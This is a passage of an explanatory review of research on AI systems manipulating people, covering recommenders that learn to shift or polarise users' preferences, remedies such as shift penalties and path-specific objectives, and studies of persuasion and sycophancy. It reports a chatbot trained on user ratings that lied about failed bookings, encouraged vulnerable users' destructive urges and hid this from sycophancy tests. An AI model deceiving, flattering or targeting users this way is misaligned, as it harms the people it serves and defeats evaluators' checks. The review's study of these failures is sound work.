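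The evidence for shared interest is stronger because Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the players' shared interest within a single game. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper now led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return, and the opponent's average payoff rose from 0.10 to 2.86. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent both averaged 3.96.

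The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. At the equilibrium of that game, the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects, because only the shaper values the other player's gains. Under the original payoffs, the opponent would then earn 4 points per round and the shaper would earn none.

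## Why would a recommender system gain from changing what users want?

A recommender system, which chooses the articles, videos or products that a person sees, can have the same incentive as the shapers. If its reward is the number of clicks, it can earn more by getting better at finding what the user already likes. It can also earn more by shifting the user's preferences in ways that lead to more clicks, even though the reward has no term for influence.

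### How a reward for clicks can favour changing tastes

In a hypothetical example, a user clicks on 50 per cent of the items that match their current tastes. If the recommender instead shows different content for five steps, the user clicks on only 30 per cent of it during those steps, but then has acquired a taste for it and clicks on 90 per cent.

| Planning horizon | Clicks from catering to present tastes | Clicks from shifting them |
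|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 steps (break-even) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 20 steps | 10 | 15 |

Shifting the user's tastes loses 0.2 clicks on each of the first five steps, or 1 click in all, and gains 0.4 on every later step, so it takes another 2.5 steps to recover the loss. Shifting therefore earns more clicks than catering to the user's current tastes only if the recommender plans at least eight steps ahead. If the recommender has no fixed horizon but discounts future clicks, shifting is better at any discount factor above about 0.80.

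*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. In its setup, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and one particular action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy causes the switch, provided the horizon is long enough. In the example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.5 clicks per step.

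The recommender does not need to represent the user's tastes to learn this. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate the point with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records look identical to the recommender, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest is a hidden variable that affects her clicks, and recommendations can change it. This creates a second causal route to reward:

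- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → preferences → later clicks → reward

The second route gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent has this incentive if it would matter to the agent to be able to choose its effect on some variable separately from all its other effects. This would matter to the recommender in the example, because changing the user's tastes brings in more clicks.

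Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for exploiting this route. They distinguish between a system that could learn user tampering, because the incentive exists, and one that has learned it. A system has learned it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences.

User tampering differs from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function. In user tampering, the reward for a click stays the same, but the recommender changes how often the user clicks. Several remedies for reward tampering don't carry over because they assume that the hidden variable has no effect on what the agent observes next. For a recommender, the hidden variable is the user's preferences, and it learns from clicks because they reflect those preferences.

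### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to do this. Their program recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on a 2018 study of social media users.

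The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used the same stages on partisan users it had not been trained on. Opposing articles did not change the centrist user's preferences, so the recommender catered to those preferences.

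The experiment shows that a recommender can discover a rule for how users become polarised from clicks alone, and use it differently on different people. It can't show how easily real people become polarised, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves. They also chose a simple learning algorithm that will find the best policy in a small problem like this one if it trains long enough.

A much cruder recommender earned similar total rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that safer policies can do nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect because ten random recommendations would include about three from the opposing side, enough to polarise a partisan user a little.

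### Why a short horizon may not be enough

In the example of the user with changing tastes, a designer could remove the incentive by limiting the recommender's horizon to seven steps. The extreme version is a myopic recommender, which considers only the next click. It would never give up a click now to gain more later, but it still has an incentive to influence users when the reward is immediate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A recommender with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait because it would count the clicks lost later. That was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

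A longer horizon therefore makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to benefit from them, but it also makes the system account for downsides that a myopic system would ignore. The best horizon depends on which kinds of influence are available, and no single horizon removes them all.

A system may also pursue long-term gains when its designer intended it to be myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

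One of their tests is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point on the next step, much as the recommender loses clicks at first by showing five steps of unfamiliar content. An agent that maximizes only its points on the current step should always defect, and agents trained by a standard method almost always defected.

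The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but selection compared their scores after their earlier choices had taken effect. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well and were copied, and in large populations cooperation became common.

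Cooperation could also emerge without selection. The team trained an agent by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and gave future rewards no weight. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. These lopsided samples could make cooperation look about as good as defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

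Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which article a user would click on. Showing an article made the user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. When the team compared recommenders of equal accuracy, they found this extra change only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive.

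The team's proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners between separate copies of the environment, so if a learner changes one copy for later gain, the next learner gets the benefit. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Estimating a preference shift before it happens

If a designer can't rely on the horizon, another approach is to predict how a recommender will change its users and penalise changes that look suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this with the data that recommenders already collect. Their method has three steps:

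1. A neural network reads a user's history, consisting of the lists of items shown and the items chosen, and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. A choice model turns these preferences into a probability for each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices that users actually made.
3. To test a new recommender, the program lets it pick a list, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

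The designer must supply the choice model, but the network learns from the data how preferences change. In simulation, its estimates were almost as good as those of a method given the true rules for how preferences change.

The designer then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from them as potentially unwanted. They do not try to define good changes in general. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, which is how those preferences would have developed without the system. Ideally, this would be how they develop when the user can see and consider all the available content. The researchers approximate it with a recommender that shows items at random.

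The distance from a safe shift is the engagement that a recommender's items produce, minus the engagement that the same items would have produced if the user had kept the safe preferences. If x is the item chosen at each step, u the user's actual preferences and u_safe the safe ones, then

D = Σ E[ x · u − x · u_safe ], summed over the steps.

In the example with a 20-step horizon, the shifted user makes 15 clicks. With their original tastes, the user would have made only 6 clicks on the same items, so the distance is 9. If the recommender caters to the original tastes instead, the distance is 0.

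The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three equally weighted scores, which measure engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. If the user's tastes would not have changed naturally, catering to them scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and shifting them scores 15 + 6 + 6 = 27, so the recommender caters. But the penalty only makes shifting less attractive and does not rule it out. If the shifted user clicked 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, shifting would again score higher over any horizon longer than 65 steps.

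Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. They designed the simulation so that users with certain other preferences would choose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A long-horizon recommender drove users away from their initial preferences and toward one cluster of these easier-to-engage preferences. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the average engagement per user over a whole interaction, judged by each set of preferences.

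| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, but users would have disliked its choices if their preferences had stayed the same or developed naturally. With the penalty, users would have liked the choices under those preferences, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company that earns money from engagement might not accept. The penalised version's high sum is less informative, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

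These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and scored with the users' true preferences, neither of which a real designer would have. When the team trained and scored recommenders with the learned user model instead, the penalised version still scored higher, with an estimated sum of 15.15 against 7.17 for the unpenalised one. The true sums were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the harmful, unpenalised recommender's sum at more than twice its true value. It also estimated that recommender's score under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. A designer could use such a model to compare recommenders, but it would be risky to approve any recommender whose estimated score reached a fixed threshold.

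### Removing the reward that flows through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes stopping the system from getting any reward by shifting preferences, instead of penalising the shift. The method suits what the paper calls delicate parts of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

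The designer first chooses a default action or policy. The method then scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would under the default and the action's other effects happened as usual. In the example, the default doesn't change the user's tastes, so 20 steps of new content score 0.3 × 20 = 6 clicks and catering scores 10. Catering still scores higher even if a shifted user would click on everything, because the calculation excludes those extra clicks. The system can still earn reward in other ways, such as giving good service that brings users back.

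In a small test, an agent earns 1 point by taking a long path to an ice-cream cone and 10 points by taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because it is scored as if the person stayed put. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the environment without having an incentive to cause them.

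Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Path-specific objectives did not stop the drift entirely, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate one that kept showing people their favourite topics changed them more.

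The method is therefore safe only if the user's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended effects on them are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. A safe-shift penalty also covers unintended effects, but it can discourage good changes. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, since people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

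Both methods require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effect, so a designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The simplest assumption is that preferences stay as they are, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this poorly serves someone who develops a new interest independently. The system's model of that person would be outdated, so it would keep showing them too little of what they now want.

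### Whose preferences should judge the result?

A deeper objection is that no uninfluenced set of preferences exists to serve as the standard. A recommender has to show something, and even a random list influences the person who reads it. An empty page or an alphabetical list would be a different baseline, with different effects. Age, friends and experience also change people's tastes, and not always for the better.

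The verdict on the example depends on which tastes the designer uses to judge it.

| Tastes used to judge 20 steps | Catering | Shifting |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original tastes | 10 | 6 |
| The user's tastes at each moment | 10 | 15 |
| The user's tastes at the end | 10 | 18 |

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine eight such standards and find problems with all of them. Rewarding clicks roughly amounts to judging each moment by the user's tastes at that moment. In one of their examples, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His first exposure to conspiracy content scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Judging everything by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom, because his original objections no longer count.

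Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy by this standard keeps him a conspiracy theorist and pulls him back if he changes his mind. The standard also doesn't remove every incentive to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy.

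The natural shift avoids freezing a person's preferences, but it rules out helping them become wiser than they would have become alone, which is the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The most cautious standard in the paper allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

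Mathematics cannot settle the choice, because very different situations can have the same scores. Suppose Bob hates exercise, and the system can turn him into someone who loves it. Many people would approve of this influence, even if every score is the same as before. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

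Later papers examine more closely how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change has a stronger claim to legitimacy if it comes from thinking through all the information, so the paper argues that designers need to understand the mechanism behind a change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with the system itself. Measuring how well the system satisfies those preferences therefore doesn't show whether it respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population, and reports a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how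 AI systems influence the development of human preferences.

Judging the process fits the objection better than searching for an untouched set of preferences, but it requires information about a person's reasoning that clicks do not provide. Baselines can still be useful despite the objection. In the 2022 simulation, the long-horizon recommender without a penalty scored worst by both initial and natural preferences. When a recommender scores poorly by several imperfect baselines, a designer has good reason to investigate it without first deciding which baseline is right.

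### How far the parallel with influence rewards goes

Like an influence reward, a reward for clicks doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the person or agent affected. In the example, shifting the user's tastes would bring in 15 clicks whether the new content were language lessons or gambling tips. Harm reduces the reward only if it reduces later clicks, as when clickbait makes users lose trust.

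However, a recommender rewarded for clicks influences users only as a means to get more clicks, whereas an influence reward makes influence itself the goal. The recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans left the centrist user's preferences alone because it could not gain by trying to change them. An agent with an influence reward gains from any change in its target's behaviour, useful or not. The two rewards can even favour opposite kinds of target. A user who clicks on everything is ideal for a recommender rewarded for clicks but would earn it no influence reward, because what it showed would not affect whether the user clicked.

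Some recommenders could have influence as their goal. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed rewards to encourage one simulated recommender to polarise users' political beliefs and another to depolarise them. Unlike an influence reward, these rewards still specify the direction in which beliefs should change.

A designer can remove an influence reward by setting its weight β to zero. A recommender has no such term, so its designer must either change how clicks count, as Farquhar and colleagues do, or penalise shifts in what users want.

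A recommender's user also differs from a trained target, which has a fixed reward and can learn to ignore messages that don't help it earn that reward. The user does not train alongside the system, and the user's own preferences change. Once they have changed, the user wants to click on the new content and may feel no loss that would prompt resistance.

Real people can notice what a recommender is doing, compare its recommendations with other sources and stop using it. The simulated users had fixed rules for how each item changed them and could not learn that a recommender was exploiting those rules. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the incentive to manipulate than of how well manipulation would work on people.

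## Have systems trained on human reactions been seen to manipulate people?

Evidence about how recommenders and chatbots affect real people comes from experiments on social media feeds, a chatbot update that relied partly on users' ratings, and language models that researchers selected or prompted for persuasiveness. The observed effects include shifts in political opinion, flattery and a fall in accuracy. The clearest case of a system learning to single out vulnerable people still comes from a simulation.

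### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran with active US users of the social network X in the summer of 2023, working independently of the company. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed in which an algorithm added posts from other accounts and changed the order. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

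Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so their assignment either switched the algorithm on or left it off. The other 3,759 started with the algorithm on.

| Share of users who | Stayed off | Switched on | Stayed on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
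| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The team combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take a typical user from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

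Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left it. Switching the algorithm off therefore does not undo its earlier effect on what a person sees. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

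This explanation also changes how to read an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. Because the experiment only tested removing the algorithm for a while, the algorithm could still have had an effect when people first encountered it.

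The X experiment measured a change in real people's opinions, but it is weaker evidence of manipulation. The algorithm favoured engaging posts, which averaged 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and engagement is only a proxy for influence. Conservative posts could have become more common because they drew reactions or because of other choices in the algorithm's design. The experiment also did not compare the algorithm with one that had learned as if posts could not change people's preferences, which is the test for user tampering. Whether the shift harmed anyone has to be inferred, and the answer depends on which of a person's opinions is used as the baseline.

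### What a short experiment can rule out

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments of a different kind, with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube's interface and manipulated its recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", which many critics blame for polarisation. They found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes.

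In these experiments the researchers decided how to skew the recommendations, so no system was learning to earn a reward from the participants' reactions. The result therefore bears on one step in the argument, whether a slanted selection of videos changes what people think. If it doesn't, a recommender has little to gain by slanting its selection to change their opinions.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes before the survey. A slow shift would be almost undetectable after so short a time. If people in the X experiment used the site for half an hour a day, and the shift of 0.12 standard deviations built up evenly over seven weeks, 23 minutes would account for about 0.002 standard deviations. A comparison between two groups of 4,500 people has a standard error of about 0.02, over ten times as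 large. Researchers would need nearly nine million participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

The assumptions in this calculation are rough. A session of political videos has more political content than half an hour on X, where much of the feed is entertainment, so its effect per minute could be larger. The null result is good evidence that a single session doesn't radicalise many viewers, but it provides little evidence about the effects of months of use. A short study can also overestimate the lasting effect if it measures a change of opinion immediately and the change soon fades.

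### A chatbot that targeted vulnerable users

A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a language model can write a different message for each person. Companies usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but ratings from users are free and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from user ratings.

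The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the kinds of reply rated up more likely and those rated down less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles of rating and training.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them because they gave it good ratings when it did.

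The team then made the therapy task more realistic by having only some users, whom they call "gameable", reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose gameable users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most points by encouraging gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice, however few gameable users there are.

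| Chatbot's policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 1.00 |

If the chatbot could not tell users apart, encouragement would get more reward than honesty only when more than half of them were gameable. When it can tell them apart, encouraging only the gameable users gets more reward than being honest with everyone, as long as there are any gameable users. In the experiment, the chatbot could use a description of each user's background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result also held when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in some other way.

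Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent of users gameable scored about the same as the original model. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

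When the team let the trained therapist model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so these justifications may not be evidence of intent.

Williams and colleagues rewarded the chatbot for approval, which is a proxy for influence, and used simulated users. They measured how often the chatbot gave harmful replies, so any harm to people is an inference. They also wrote the instructions that made the gameable users reward encouragement. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users rate chatbots this way. It is plausible that some do, but the experiment could not establish this. As supporting evidence from real people, they cite a user study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead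 evaluators about factual and coding questions. Annotators are harder than users to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists replies that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

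OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this addition and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

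Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will get better ratings both in training and in the trial.

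The episode shows that rewarding approval can go wrong outside a simulation, at a company that said it had 500 million weekly users at the time. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not compare versions trained with and without the new signal. OpenAI also published no measurements of harm to users, so the harm is inferred from the kinds of replies the model gave. Its account does not show that the model had learned to target particular people, although OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

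### Models trained to win an audience

Training a model on people's approval can reward it for telling them what they already want to hear. A seller or a political campaign wants to change what people do, and could instead train a model on whether it succeeds. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote competing messages about real products, candidates and news stories. A third language model played an audience of 20 different people, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.

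In the more successful of two training methods, the models learned to write the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments. The table compares each trained model with its original version. The last two columns give the share of messages that an automated check flagged as misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
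|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary mostly gives relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. For example, the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of social media posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods.

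The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used facts such as age and income instead of short biographies, the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18 per cent across both models and training methods, but election disinformation did not rise on average.

In one check, real people compared pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. If the automated check for deception was roughly right, deception can explain only a little of this advantage. The automated check flagged 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches. Even if people had chosen all of those instead of half, that would account for only 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split. The automated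 check may have missed vaguer exaggerations, such as a claim about "high-quality materials" that the product's description did not support.

These simulations rewarded influencing a choice in the direction the seller or candidate wanted. El and Zou measured deception in the messages, but not whether anyone bought a worse product or came to believe something false.

### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

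*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied political persuasion in 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the persuading models' factual claims. The fact-checking model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

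In part of the study, the team came close to rewarding influence on real people. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a possible reply will change the other person's belief. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This score favoured only changes towards the assigned position, whereas the formula of Jaques and colleagues rewards a change in any direction. The team also used the score to choose among replies without retraining the model that wrote them.

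For open models with ordinary conversational training, the method increased persuasion by 2.32 points on the 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, it increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. Training open models to imitate successful conversations increased the accuracy of their claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

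Ordinary product training sometimes made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI had presumably not trained it to win political arguments, so a model can become more persuasive and less accurate without a persuasion reward.

The number of claims the models made seems to have mattered more to their persuasiveness than falsehoods did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly more. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. That works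 out at about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, or roughly seven times as many.

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in opinion. The study measured influence on people and the accuracy of what they heard, but any harm from the inaccurate claims remains an inference.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information, but no special training for it. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for an average of eight hours and could earn bonuses for doing well. In a separate test, AI was more than three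 times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The models' advantage again seems to come from the amount of information they give. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached using the AI that had beaten them.

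Persuading someone with a lot of accurate information can be legitimate influence, but it is harder to defend when the person cannot tell which claims are accurate. The argument that listeners can safely ignore unhelpful messages assumes that they learn from experience which ones help. Someone who hears 22 claims about immigration or tax in one conversation has little chance to check them, and may never find out that six or seven were wrong.

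## Can agents be rewarded only for influence that benefits others?

An influencer rewarded for any change in its target's behaviour can earn as much by harming the target as by helping it. One remedy is to reward only changes that leave the target better off, and researchers have proposed several formulas that approximate this. These formulas worked well in small games, but each can still reward some kind of harm or fail to reward help. Other proposals leave the influencer's reward unchanged and make the target harder to exploit.

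### From changed actions to changed returns

Jaques and colleagues sketch this idea at the end of their paper, where they suggest that agents could develop a form of "empathy" by simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function, which estimates the return that the other agent can expect from its current situation. They give no formula or experiment. Their influencers learn to predict a target's actions by watching it, but those actions don't reveal whether the target has gained or lost, as in the earlier example of pointing and blocking.

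Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula, the Value of Interaction. It takes the target's expected return given the influencer's actual position and action, and subtracts the average return over the positions and actions that the influencer might have had instead. Zhou and colleagues later adapted it to score single actions, and call the result value influence. If Q(a) is the target's expected return when the influencer takes action a, and p(ã) is the probability that the influencer would choose action ã, then

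v(a) = Q(a) − Σ p(ã) Q(ã), summed over the actions ã.

This has the same form as the influence reward but uses the target's returns instead of its action probabilities, so harming the target can now make it negative.

Wang and colleagues split the effect into a change in the target's immediate reward and a change in where the target is likely to end up. The second part is

γ (1 − p̄/p) V,

where V is the value of the place the target reached, p is the probability of reaching it given what the influencer did, p̄ is the average probability over what the influencer might have done, and γ discounts the future. In an invented example, an influencer stands on a switch, which raises the target's chance of getting through a door from an average of 0.3 to 0.9. The far side of the door is worth 10 points and the near side 1. Ignoring the discount, the influencer scores (1 − 0.3/0.9) × 10 = 6.7 if the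 target gets through and (1 − 0.7/0.1) × 1 = −6 if it doesn't. The average is 5.4, which is exactly how much the target's expected value has risen.

A simpler scheme would give the influencer a share of the target's total expected reward. Wang and colleagues tried this too, and found that it confused the agents, because a target's expected reward also changes for reasons unrelated to the influencer. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise.

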